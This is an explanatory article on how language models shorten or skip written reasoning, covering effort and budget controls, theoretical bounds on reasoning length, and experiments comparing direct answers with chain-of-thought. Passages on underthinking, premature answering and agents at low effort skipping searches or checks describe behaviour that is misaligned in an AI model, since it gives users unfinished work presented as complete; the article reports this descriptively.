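# Whether language models shorten or skip reasoning, and what it does to accuracy

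## What it means for a model to shorten or skip reasoning

Large language models answer questions by continuing text. They do better on many questions when they write out reasoning before the answer, and since late 2024 developers have trained models specifically to do this. Because the reasoning takes time and costs money, developers and users look for ways to shorten or skip it, and models sometimes shorten it without being asked. "Shortened reasoning" can therefore refer to several different things, and whether the answers get worse depends on what was left out.

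### How a model writes

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models, released for anyone to download, with a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. To continue a text, a model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one, either the most likely or one drawn at random, weighted by the probabilities, then adds it to the text and runs the model again on the extended text. The model runs 300 times to write a reply of 300 tokens.

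A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, however hard the question is. The larger gpt-oss model has 36 layers and the smaller one has 24. Writing more tokens gives the model more passes through these layers, and every token already written is input for the next one. Once the model writes down a partial result, it can use it for the rest of the reply.

For example, a model might be asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. If the reply has to open with the answer, the network must do both the subtraction and the addition in its layers before it writes anything. If the model first writes "23 − 20 = 3", only 3 + 6 remains. There are limits to how much a network can work out without writing, and how much is a question for theory. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for its Claude models, makes the same point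 in practical terms, saying that an answer in a single pass leaves no room for scratch work, checking, or changing approach halfway.

### Chain-of-thought

The apples example comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which gave the practice its name. A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps, in ordinary language, that a model writes before its final answer. At the time, people usually got a model to do a task by putting a few solved examples before the question. Wei and colleagues, at Google, kept that method but added written-out working between the question and the answer in each example. For most of their arithmetic tests, they used the same eight examples, which they wrote by hand. Large models imitated the format and wrote out their own working.

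The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes earlier work in which other groups trained models to write out intermediate steps, and Nye and colleagues tried intermediate computations they called "scratchpads", mostly on computer programs. Wei and colleagues later showed that no training was necessary.

A few months later, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) showed that the examples were optional. Kojima, Gu and colleagues began the model's reply with "Let's think step by step" and ran the model twice. The first run produced the working. The second received the question and the working, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and produced the answer. Most current systems still have this split between reasoning and answer built in.

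### Reasoning models and their controls

A reasoning model writes out its working without being prompted because its developers trained it to. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, credits OpenAI's o1 with popularizing the idea and DeepSeek with publishing a recipe for it about four months later, alongside its model R1. The recipe uses reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that is rewarded. The model attempts math and programming problems that software can check. It receives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for an incorrect one, plus a further reward for putting the reply in the right format. The reasoning trace, which is the text before the final answer, is not rewarded directly, but models trained this way still learned to write explanations, back up and correct themselves. The reward doesn't depend on the trace's length, so the length a model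 settles into is a by-product of getting answers right.

Developers then added controls over the length, and these differ in what they act on.

A thinking mode setting turns a model's built-in reasoning on or off. Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, supports both modes in the same network. During training, the developers mixed examples containing reasoning with examples whose thinking section was blank, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). To switch thinking off, the software starts the reply with an empty thinking section, and the model continues from there with its answer (*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, 2026). The model can still reason in the answer itself. According to *Thinking*, Google's guide to this feature in its Gemini models, "reasoning-style text might still be present" when the thinking budget of two Gemini 2.5 models is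 set to zero.

An effort setting lets users choose among named levels. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models on three, and a user selects one by putting a phrase such as "Reasoning: low" in the instructions. OpenAI now lists up to seven for its commercial models, from none to max, though no level guarantees a particular number of tokens. Anthropic's *Effort* calls the setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and on Claude models it affects everything the model writes, including its calls to outside tools such as a search engine. The same level can produce different amounts of thinking on different models, as it does on Claude Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5. According to UK AISI's *Reasoning*, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software has to translate one common scale into each company's own values.

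A token budget sets a numerical limit on reasoning, and a model that can see the limit can plan to finish within it. *HRBench* (2026), a benchmark of strategies for switching between thinking modes, prompts an open model called Seed-OSS to set a budget that suits the problem and keep count of the tokens it uses. The prompt includes a sample trace with a running tally, such as 200 tokens used and 800 remaining. *S1Arena-MM* (2026), a test of models that handle images and video, doesn't show the model a limit. It lets the model write a trace of up to 2,048 tokens, then cuts that trace after 128 tokens, 256 tokens, and so on, adds the marker that ends the thinking section, and records the answer.

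Some caps exist only to keep a model from generating text forever. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes small Qwen models that never closed their thinking section on some prompts. Its evaluators imposed a limit of 32,000 tokens, which they called generous but arbitrary.

Models also differ in what they do when a user sets none of these controls. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 performs no reasoning by default, according to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, a reference page for programmers. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests for no reasoning, and several current Claude models, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, do not allow users to turn thinking off. An experiment that compares a model with and without reasoning may therefore be impossible to run on the latest systems through their official controls.

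### Six kinds of shortened reasoning

The apples problem looks different under each of the things that people mean by the phrase.

In the simplest case, the model gives an answer without writing any reasoning. For a problem that works out as 23 − 20 + 6 = 9, it replies only "9", or perhaps "27", the wrong direct answer in Wei and colleagues' illustration. Some experimenters just ask for the number alone. The model can still write "23 − 20 + 6 = 9", so this requested baseline may contain some reasoning. Others use a forced baseline, in which they begin the answer themselves with words like "The answer is" and stop the output after a few tokens, leaving no room for working.

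A cut from outside interrupts reasoning partway through. Qwen3's budget control, for example, stops the trace at the user's limit and inserts a sentence saying, in effect, that time is short and the model must give its solution now. If the trace has only reached "23 − 20 = 3" in the apples problem, the answer depends on how well the model can finish an addition it has not written down, and it might well answer 3. In an early exit, the software stops the trace only once some signal suggests that the answer is settled. A good early exit in the apples problem would come after "3 + 6 = 9" and before the model starts to check its sum.

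A user can also ask for less reasoning by requesting brevity or lowering the effort setting. The model might then write "23 − 20 + 6 = 9" instead of working through the problem in four sentences. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* suggests the phrase "Answer directly without deliberating" and cautions that the result can depend on the exact wording. The model still determines where the trace ends, and on a harder problem it may write at length despite the request.

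Training can make a model reason briefly by default, even when the user hasn't asked for it and sees no setting for it. A developer might apply a length penalty, which subtracts a little from the reward for every token in the trace, until the model habitually writes "3, then 9" and stops. If these traces are too terse for some problem, changing the prompt may or may not restore the missing steps.

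Some models also stop early unprompted. The model has room to continue and the user wants a full solution, but the trace reads "20 gone leaves 3, so the answer is 3". In other cases, the model starts on a sound approach, switches to another, and never returns. Researchers call both behaviors underthinking. They are hard to separate from the previous case, since every habit of a model comes from training in some way. The difference is whether anyone set out to make the reasoning shorter. The distinction is even less clear for Claude models, because skipping is partly intentional. Those that adapt their thinking to the request may answer a simple factual question with no thinking section at all.

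The last kind, premature answering, is about information more than length. Suppose the problem says that the cafeteria used 20 of its 23 apples and then bought some more, but doesn't say how many. A model that answers "9" has guessed the number bought, while one that answers "3" has ignored the purchase. The model should have asked for the number, or checked the delivery note if it had access to one. A long trace doesn't prevent premature answering, because a model can reason at length without getting the missing information. This kind can overlap with the others. Anthropic warns that in long prompts for agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with tools, Claude Haiku 5.5 at low effort is more likely to skip a search, skip a check or stop early. One setting can thus produce several kinds of shortening at once.

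### What is on the page and what is not

A model's output can include both reasoning and an answer, and the length of one can change without the other. The gpt-oss models write their reasoning in a channel labeled "analysis" and their answer in one labeled "final". The apples question might get half a page of reasoning and a one-digit answer or, with thinking off, no reasoning and a three-paragraph explanation. According to Anthropic, changing the effort setting on Claude Fable 5.2 barely alters the length of its replies, so a reader who looked only at the reply would miss the change in reasoning.

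Most users of commercial systems cannot check the reasoning. OpenAI hides its text but charges for the tokens and reports how many there were. Anthropic returns at most a summary written by a different model, so the summary's length is a poor guide to the length of the original. Studies that need the text of a trace therefore rely heavily on open models.

Counting tokens is a poor way to detect reasoning, even when the full text is available. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, illustrate this with six replies to "42+79=?" that give the same final answer but differ in what comes before it. In the apples example, "Let me think about this carefully. The answer is 9" contains no reasoning step, while the much shorter "3 + 6 = 9" contains one. Lei and colleagues therefore treat three common signs of "no thinking" as unreliable: a disabled thinking mode, a missing thinking section,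 and a short output. They look instead for a deduction, computation or comparison in the visible text.

They also restrict their claims to that visible text, which matters because a step missing from the text may still have taken place inside the network. When a model answers "9" outright, its layers may have computed 3 along the way or matched the question to something similar in the training data, and the reply would look the same. Written steps also need not be the ones that produced the answer. Wei and colleagues noted that a full account of the computations behind an answer remained an open question, and Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes the continuing argument over the word "reasoning". Raschka recommends treating "reasoning model" as a technical term for a model that writes an intermediate trace, without expecting it to reason as humans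 do. In the same sense, a model that "skips reasoning" doesn't write the steps, whether or not it computes them internally.

### Why accuracy has to be measured

The number of tokens saved doesn't by itself show how accuracy changes. In a sample trace from Google's guide, the model solves x² + 4x + 4 = 0 by factoring and gets x = −2. It then solves the equation again with the quadratic formula and by completing the square, and finally substitutes −2 into the original equation. Stopping after the factoring would not have changed the answer here, but on a problem where the factoring contained a mistake, it would have removed the checks that could catch it. In the apples problem, omitting only the six or seven tokens of "3 + 6 = 9" could lead to a wrong answer.

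Models sometimes reach a right answer, keep reasoning, and change it to a wrong one. This is the worst form of overthinking, and shortening such a trace would raise accuracy.

So a technique that halves the tokens may have removed repetition, or needed work, or some of each on different questions. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) similarly note that when a prompt or setting is claimed to make reasoning more efficient, a shorter trace may only show that the model stopped sooner. To find out what was lost, an experimenter has to score the answers with and without the shortening, preferably on the same questions. The questions also have to be hard enough, because most current models would probably get the apples problem right under any of the first five kinds of shortening, and a test made up of such problems would suggest that reasoning can be removed without losing accuracy. OpenAI cautions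 that a model can reach a cap on total output while it is still reasoning, before any visible answer appears. If an experimenter marks that blank as wrong, the score falls even where the trace already contained the right number.

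## Theory: how many written steps a problem needs

A network can do the subtraction and addition in the apples problem before it writes anything. Theorists have tried to establish how much a network can work out in a single pass like this, and how many written steps a problem needs when one pass isn't enough. Proofs about what networks can compute show that some problems need more written reasoning as the question gets larger. But theories of how errors build up predict that past a certain length, more reasoning lowers accuracy.

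### Why writing adds depth

Most current language models are transformers, networks in which each layer uses a mechanism called attention to let every position in the text draw on earlier positions. During one pass, a layer can use only the output of the layer below, so the number of layers limits how many operations can be chained so that each depends on the one before. A longer question gives the network more positions to process in parallel, but it doesn't add layers. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe this in *Ceiling of a Task* as computation that gets wider but no deeper.

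Suppose someone shuffles five cups many times, describes each shuffle, and asks for the final order. If a network writes down the order after every shuffle, each step is easy because it requires only the previous order and the next shuffle. A network that must answer without writing these steps has to combine all the shuffles inside its layers. It could merge neighboring shuffles in pairs, then merge the results, and so on, which takes about ten rounds for 1,000 shuffles. A model with 36 layers might therefore manage 1,000 shuffles if it had learned this method in training. But longer lists need more rounds, and the model's number of layers is fixed.

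Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) state in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that, without written steps, a network's depth limits how many operations it can do one after another, and that writing T steps raises this limit to T.

### What a given number of steps makes possible

To prove limits on answers given without written steps, theorists treat one pass through the model as a circuit of fixed depth. Its gates can take any number of inputs, and some can check whether most of their inputs are on. TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve when the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input length.

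Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, showed that a transformer of bounded depth cannot directly solve basic arithmetic problems and equations of every length unless its size grows faster than any power of the input length. A transformer of constant size can solve both if it writes out the derivation in ordinary mathematical notation. The same holds for dynamic programming, a broad family of methods that solve a problem by storing the answers to smaller versions of it.

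In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) studied how the number of written steps affects which problems a transformer can solve. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length (about 10 steps for 1,000 items), the transformer gains little power, and they found no concrete reasoning problem where the steps would help. If it grows in proportion to the input length, the transformer can simulate any finite automaton, a machine that reads one symbol at a time and is always in one of a fixed set of states. The cups problem is an example, and its states are the 120 possible orders. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in time bounded by such a power. The constructions assume a slightly modified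 architecture.

In Li and colleagues' version, every circuit with T gates has a constant-depth transformer that computes the same function in about T written steps.

These proofs are about what a network could do with some setting of its weights. They don't show that training finds that setting, or that a model with the ability will use it on a given question.

### The assumptions behind the limits

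The limits on direct answers mostly rest on conjectures. Tracking automata is among the hardest problems in a class called NC¹, and it is impossible in a single pass only if NC¹ is larger than TC⁰. Researchers widely believe this but had not proved it when these papers appeared. Merrill and Sabharwal need similar conjectures for two harder problems: finding whether a path connects two points in a network of one-way links, and solving systems of linear equations. To show that a logarithmic number of steps doesn't help with these two, they assume that a computer with only logarithmic memory cannot solve them.

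Li and colleagues prove that if a network stores each number with a fixed number of digits, as real ones do, it can directly answer only problems in a smaller class, AC⁰, whose circuits have no majority gates. Shuffling five objects is provably outside that class, so this limit doesn't depend on a conjecture.

Merrill and Sabharwal also showed that chains with a linear number of steps cannot handle every context-free language (the kind of nested structure that simple grammars describe) unless a computer can parse all such languages in roughly n² time, where n is the input length. The best general method they knew takes about as long as multiplying two n-by-n matrices, but they knew of no proof that parsing in n² time is impossible.

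### Lower bounds on the length of reasoning

For someone who wants to shorten a trace, the minimum number of steps matters more. One general way to bound it uses running time. Running a transformer is itself an algorithm, so if every algorithm for a problem takes at least a certain time, the chain of thought must be long enough to take that time too. *Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) works out this bound and finds it nearly useless in practice. A single pass already takes time proportional to the square of the input length n, so the bound for a problem that needs time t is only about t/n² tokens, and almost nobody has proved strong enough minimum times for specific problems. The argument does imply that NP-hard problems, such as scheduling with many conflicting constraints, have no chains of polynomial length unless P equals NP.

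Stronger bounds can be proved for a simplified transformer. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) assume that each attention head, the unit that retrieves information from earlier text, reads from exactly one position instead of blending many. Under this assumption, they prove that several problems need a number of written steps at least proportional to the input's length. The simplest is parity, which means deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s has an even or odd number of 1s. If the chain were shorter, it would be possible to fix some of the input bits so that the attention heads read only from those. The fixed bits would then determine the output, even though most of the bits could still change. This is impossible for parity, because flipping any single bit changes the answer. Multiplication, finding a median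 and finding a path through a graph also need chains of linear length.

The fact that every bit can matter is not enough for the proof. A network may also have to consider every bit to decide whether all the bits are 1, but a single attention head can do this with no written steps by detecting any 0.

Amiri and colleagues also trained small transformers on parity strings of up to 500 bits and gave them only every k-th step of the full chain. The models still succeeded for k up to about 3. Around two thirds of the steps could therefore be removed, which is consistent with a linear lower bound.

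Tomlinson and colleagues simplify in another way. They allow attention to blend, but let only a fixed number of summary bits and a fixed number of directly looked-up tokens pass from the earlier part of the text to the later part. They then construct pairs of inputs that have different answers but that the model cannot distinguish at any step of its reasoning, so it must get one of them wrong. Under this limit, three problems need a number of reasoning tokens that grows linearly with the input: deciding whether a string has more 1s than 0s, finding three numbers, including the last in the list, that sum to zero in modular arithmetic, and finding a path through a graph. In their tests, the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 grew roughly in proportion to the input on all three, and performance fell substantially when the token budget was too small.

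Different problems are hard in the two simplified models. Parity needs a long chain in Amiri and colleagues' model but none in Tomlinson and colleagues'. Deciding whether a string has more 1s than 0s needs a long chain in the second model, yet a single majority gate can do it in the circuits that define TC⁰. Real transformers struggle to learn parity on long strings even though researchers have constructed transformers that compute it directly, and Amiri and colleagues attribute the difficulty to how training works. A proof that a problem needs n steps is therefore about one idealized model, and it applies to a deployed model only to the extent that the idealization captures what limits the deployed one.

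The bounds also describe only how the number of tokens must grow with the size of the input, not the constant that multiplies it. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro often used far more tokens than the theory required, so cutting every trace by 30% could be harmless on a problem with a linear lower bound, while a fixed limit of 500 tokens would eventually fail as inputs grow. Experiments such as those in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) address the constant directly by looking for the fewest tokens a model needs on individual questions.

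### Every step is another chance of error

This doesn't imply that adding more steps helps once the necessary ones are there. *When More is Less* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that a model can make a mistake at any step. Splitting a problem into more steps makes each one easier, but the model then has more steps to get right.

In an invented example, a model splits a problem with a load of 12 into N equal steps. A step of size d fails with probability 0.01 + 0.002d², and the answer is right only if every step succeeds.

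| Steps (N) | Size of each step | Chance that a step fails | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.298 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.042 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.018 | 0.90 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.012 | 0.87 |
| 24 | 0.5 | 0.0105 | 0.78 |

A single step is too big. With 24 steps, each is almost as safe as it can be, but the fixed 1% risk per step accumulates. The best number of steps also changes with the load and the model. Doubling the load to 24 raises it from 5 or 6 to about 11 and lowers the best accuracy to about 0.8. If a better model halves the 0.002, the best number for the original load drops to 4.

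Wu and colleagues' own model has the same shape. T is the difficulty of the task, which they measure as the number of additions in a sum, M is the capability of the model, and C is the greatest difficulty that training prepared it for. At each step the model must pose the right sub-question, which fails with probability T/C, and then answer it, which fails with probability T/(NM). The accuracy after N steps is

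A(N) = α[(1 − T/C)(1 − T/(NM))]^N,

where α is a constant. This rises and then falls as N increases, and the peak lies at N* = TZ/(M(Z + 1)), where Z is the solution below −1 of Ze^Z = −(1 − T/C)/e. Harder tasks have longer optimal chains and stronger models have shorter ones. In this simple version, doubling M exactly halves N*.

The model also predicts that reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers will shift chains towards the optimal length. When Wu and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 network this way on sums with 24 additions, it came to produce 5-step chains most often, and these gave the right answer 96% of the time.

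They found the same pattern in ordinary language models. On hard competition problems, they sampled 60 solutions of varied length per question from models in the Qwen2.5 family. The most accurate length was 14 steps for the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and 4 steps for the largest, with 72 billion. For the largest model, the longest solutions were up to 40 percentage points less accurate than those of the best length. This evidence is weaker than that from the small-network experiments because it covers only 30 questions per model, the length that scored highest may have done so partly by chance, and a solution may be long because the model was already failing to solve the problem.

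Other theories predict a peak for different reasons. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) explains it as a balance between underfitting, where the chain is too short to capture the task, and overfitting. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) derives an optimal length from the way a task divides into smaller choices. It also criticizes Wu and colleagues for relying on specific assumptions about how error grows with difficulty. In *Critical Thinking* (2025), accuracy across ten logic and tracking tasks also peaked at a certain number of tokens. But because several mechanisms predict this curve, observing it doesn't show which one is right.

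A more serious gap is that Wu and colleagues' formula has no separate term for checking. They treat verification and backtracking as more ways to divide up a task. But a step that catches an earlier mistake raises the chance of a right answer, and in the formula a mistake is always final. The formula probably fits a model that works straight through a problem better than a reasoning model that goes back over its work.

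### The attention account

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) propose in *The Deterministic Horizon* that later steps are less reliable even when they are no harder, because attention spreads over a growing text, which makes it harder for the language model to pick out the current state. In the simple version of Wu and colleagues' model, a step's error rate depends on the difficulty of the work and not on where the step falls in the trace.

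They model the error rate at step d as ε₀ + γd/L, where ε₀ is the starting rate and γ/L is the increase per step. For GPT-4o, the fitted rate starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points per step. At a constant 2%, the chance of a trace with no errors would fall to one half after about 35 steps. With the increase, it falls to one half after about 22 steps, a length they call the deterministic horizon. For a 95% chance instead of one half, the horizon is between 2 and 3 steps.

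The main tests were puzzles in which the model rearranges a row of items by swapping neighbors. GPT-4o solved 78% of the puzzles that needed 10 swaps and 34% of those that needed 30. Across twelve models, all older than the current generation, accuracy reached its halfway point between 19 and 31 steps. On puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps, the models solved 17–42% by writing out their reasoning and 76–94% when they could call a search program.

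Guo and colleagues propose two interventions to separate the two accounts. They predict that if models choose a poor length, training on traces of optimal length should add at least 5 percentage points, and a prompt that encourages longer reasoning should add more than 10. If attention is the limit, neither should help much. Training added 0.9 points and the prompt added 0.8.

The test is less decisive than these numbers make it seem. Guo and colleagues worked out the rival predictions themselves, and Wu and colleagues never made them. If each step risks an error, a prompt for more steps need not help, and accuracy can be low on hard problems even at the best length, as with the doubled load in the example. The training result comes from one 8-billion-parameter model. Telling the models exactly how many swaps a puzzle needed raised accuracy by 5.7 points on average, which passes the threshold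 set for the rival account.

The link to attention is also incomplete. Guo and colleagues estimate that attention has far more total capacity than the puzzles require, so they attribute the problem to how well it works at each step. The spreading they measured accounts for only about 11% of the growth in error, and they did not measure the rest. They conclude that both mechanisms probably contribute.

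The design of the puzzles matters more for shortened reasoning than the dispute does. A puzzle that needs 30 swaps is harder than one that needs 10, and its solution has to contain all 30. The falling curve therefore shows that long problems are difficult, but it isn't evidence that a model would do better on the same problem by writing less.

### Worst cases and ordinary questions

Most of these proofs concern the worst case. Amiri and colleagues prove that for every input length, there is some graph in which finding a path needs a linear number of steps. In another graph of the same size, the start may link directly to the goal, and a model could answer without intermediate steps.

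He and colleagues try to close this gap by looking at average accuracy. They define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth can reach over a given mix of inputs. A task can have a ceiling close to 100% even if no such circuit solves every case, because the cases that need written steps can be rare. At the other extreme, the best direct answer is no better than a guess. One example is the shuffling problem restricted to half of the possible shuffles of five objects. They trained small transformers to solve it by writing out the running result. These models succeeded at every length tested, from 8 to 128 shuffles, but fell to chance when the experimenters erased that text.

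The ceiling of a real task would show how much accuracy must depend on written reasoning, but finding the ceiling requires a mathematical description of the task and of how often each kind of input comes up. Such a description exists for shuffles but not for the questions people send to a chatbot. He et al. don't know the ceiling even for the two sets of competition mathematics problems in their tests, so they had to erase the reasoning and count the wrong answers.

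## Experiments that remove written reasoning altogether

The most direct way to measure what written reasoning adds is to have a model answer the same questions with and without it and compare the accuracy. A model that gets 80% of the questions right with reasoning and 55% without it gains 25 percentage points from chain-of-thought.

In *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), Sprague and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought prompting helps mostly on mathematics and symbolic problems. Researchers have agreed less about which models benefit. Wei and colleagues reported in 2022 that it helped only very large models and hurt most small ones. In 2025, Meincke and colleagues reported that it helped most with models that don't reason unless prompted, which are often older or smaller.

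Such comparisons have since become harder to interpret. Many models now write out their reasoning even when not asked to, and some recent ones can solve, without written reasoning, problems that earlier models could not.

### Direct answers that contain reasoning

Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, attribute part of the disagreement to how researchers obtained the direct answers. In 16 of the 20 published comparisons they collected, nothing prevented the model from reasoning in writing when it was supposed to answer directly. Some researchers had asked for the final answer alone, some had shown the model examples that contained only answers, and others had only posed the question.

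Ariel and colleagues gave the same questions to 29 open models with up to 35 billion parameters, in three conditions. For chain-of-thought, they added "Let's think step by step." For the requested baseline, they asked for the final answer without any working. For the forced baseline, they wrote the opening of an answer box into the model's reply and let the model add at most 16 tokens. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and BIG-Bench Hard (logic and language). Because small changes in wording affect accuracy, they averaged each result over 24 randomly drawn prompt templates.

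One question asks what number to multiply 10 by instead of dividing it by 2/3. When asked for only the answer, a Qwen3 model wrote 84 tokens, including the rule about reciprocals, and correctly gave 3/2. In the forced baseline, it filled the box with "10 × 3/2", which is wrong.

Models asked to answer without showing their working often gave long answers, which Ariel and colleagues define as more than 16 tokens, the limit in the forced baseline. On average, 43% of the requested answers were long on GSM8K, 43% on MATH-500 and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, the share ranged from 0% to 100% across models. Even when they were told not to show any working "under any circumstances", the models gave long answers a third of the time.

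A long answer doesn't always contain reasoning, since a model may just restate the question. Ariel and colleagues had another language model read a sample of 2,525 answers and look for any step that the question didn't already state. It found such a step in 63% of the long answers on GSM8K, 68% on MATH-500 and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard, but in at most 1% of the short answers.

These steps made a large difference to accuracy. On the MATH-500 questions that models answered at length, 38.0% of requested answers were correct, compared with 17.7% of forced answers and 46.9% of chain-of-thought answers. On the questions that models answered briefly, requested and forced answers scored about the same, at 24.3% and 27.9%. The models were also somewhat more likely to write long answers to harder questions, so the baseline tended to include reasoning where it was most useful.

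The problem also affects strong models. Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship from Alibaba, was the most accurate of the 36 models in the full study on both mathematics tests. With its reasoning mode off, it still gave long answers to 79% of the MATH-500 questions. Chain-of-thought raised its accuracy by 2.7 points over the requested baseline and by 16.0 points over the forced one.

A user who asks Qwen4-Max for only the answer can expect to lose about 2.7 points, because the model will usually reason anyway. The loss is closer to 16.0 points when the model writes no steps. Published gains measured against a baseline where the model was only asked to skip reasoning therefore tend to understate how much accuracy drops when reasoning is removed, especially for models that reason without being asked.

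### Which models gain most

Models differ so much in how often they reason in the requested baseline that their gains shrink by different amounts, which changes their ranking. Ariel and colleagues compared every pair of models to see which gained more under each baseline. The order reversed for about one pair in five (21% on MATH-500, 20% on GSM8K and 18% on BIG-Bench Hard). Some of these reversals involved tiny differences, but on MATH-500 the order also reversed for 50 of the 314 pairs whose gains differed by more than 5 points under both baselines. Prompt wording can't explain this, because two random templates under the same baseline gave the same order for 92–96% of pairs.

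The choice of baseline also affects whether the older claim that larger models gain more from written reasoning holds. Ariel and colleagues tested it on eight series of models, each released by one developer in several sizes. On MATH-500, the claim held in seven series under the requested baseline but in only four under the forced one. On BIG-Bench Hard, it held in six series under the requested baseline and in all eight under the forced one.

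Showing a model five questions with bare answers before the real question also had opposite effects in the two settings. On GSM8K, these examples lowered accuracy by 5.67 points when the model was asked for the answer and raised it by 2.87 points when the answer was forced. The examples cut the share of long answers from 43.7% to 4.0%, so the drop in accuracy was probably due in large part to the loss of reasoning that the models would otherwise have written.

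Ariel and colleagues propose a correction that needs only the lengths of the answers. Let C be a model's accuracy with chain-of-thought, F its accuracy in the forced baseline, and w the share of its requested answers that are long. If long answers score like chain-of-thought and short ones like forced answers, accuracy in the requested baseline is wC + (1 − w)F. The gain over that baseline is then

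C − [wC + (1 − w)F] = (1 − w)(C − F).

For Qwen4-Max on MATH-500, this gives 0.21 × 16.0, or about 3.4 points, which is close to the measured 2.7. Across the 29 models, the correction reduced the number of reversed pairs on MATH-500 from 84 to 24 out of 406. The number fell less on GSM8K, from 83 to 48. On BIG-Bench Hard, the correction helped only when the scoring accepted right answers in the wrong format.

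It failed on HotpotQA, which Ariel and colleagues had held back until they finished their other analyses. Its questions combine facts from several Wikipedia passages, and many of the answers are long names. Only 20% of the answers over 16 tokens contained a reasoning step, so length was a poor sign of reasoning. Chain-of-thought also had a median gain of only 0.7 points, and small differences between the baselines reversed 21% of pairs.

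The forced baseline is also flawed, because writing the start of a model's reply can change its answers in ways unrelated to reasoning. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rarely wrote any working when asked for a direct answer, yet it got 36.2% of MATH-500 right in the requested baseline and 50.7% in the forced one. Ariel and colleagues conclude that neither baseline isolates the effect of reasoning. They recommend that researchers report how they obtained the direct answer and how often it was long.

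### What happens when the answer is forced

Lei and colleagues, whose test for visible reasoning steps was described earlier, also measured how forcing an immediate answer affects accuracy. They switched off thinking in three Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then compared the models' ordinary replies with replies that the researchers had started for them with "The answer is" and an open answer box.

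| Type of question | Thinking off (% correct) | Answer begun for the model (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 83.9 | 74.7 |
| Multiple choice | 77.7 | 59.9 |
| Open-ended | 83.8 | 32.8 |

The 51-point loss on open-ended questions is one of the largest in this literature, and it occurred in models whose thinking mode was already off. These models had still been solving the problems in writing, and Lei and colleagues found an explicit inference in nearly all of their open-ended replies. A strict instruction to answer without reasoning lowered open-ended accuracy less, by about 15 points, but 62% of the replies still contained reasoning.

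The rows are hard to compare directly, partly because a model that guesses gets half of the yes-or-no questions right, so accuracy there has less room to fall. The open-ended questions were also all mathematics, so the table doesn't separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the answer format. The scoring counted only the first answer in the box, even if the model corrected it afterwards. Some models left the box empty or unclosed, so trouble with the format probably accounts for part of the drop in accuracy.

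In one test, Lei and colleagues changed only the form of the questions. They rewrote multiple-choice questions with numerical answers either as yes-or-no questions about a proposed answer or as open questions. Qwen3-32B, with thinking off but free to write before answering, got 77.8% of the original versions right, 78.9% of the yes-or-no versions and 52.6% of the open ones. It gave only the answer on 62.5% of the yes-or-no versions but always wrote more on the open ones. Some of the difference between mathematics and other subjects in studies like Sprague and colleagues' may therefore come from whether the question supplies candidate answers.

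### What models can do without writing

Forcing a model to answer without written reasoning also shows how much it can work out internally. A common test is a question with several "hops", where the answer to one lookup is needed for the next. For example, "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" has two hops.

Earlier experiments on whether models can combine two facts without written reasoning gave mixed results, partly because the facts may have appeared together in training, so a model could have memorized the combination. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) avoided this problem by training models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. Without writing out their reasoning, the models could not combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with one learned before the experiment.

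Ryan Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, returned to facts that models already know, but chose combinations unlikely to appear together in the training data. He also made sure that always guessing the most common answer would score under 5%. GPT-4 got at most 9.7% of the two-hop questions right and 3.9% of the three-hop ones. Claude Opus 4 got 17% and 5%, and Gemini 3 Pro got 46% and 18%. No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions.

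A limit on the number of hops fits the theory of what a single pass can do, but recalling the facts is also part of the difficulty. When Greenblatt put tables with all the relevant facts into the prompt and repeated the problem and the tables, Claude Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. Opus 4's best two-hop score rose from 31% to 52% when the questions used better-known facts.

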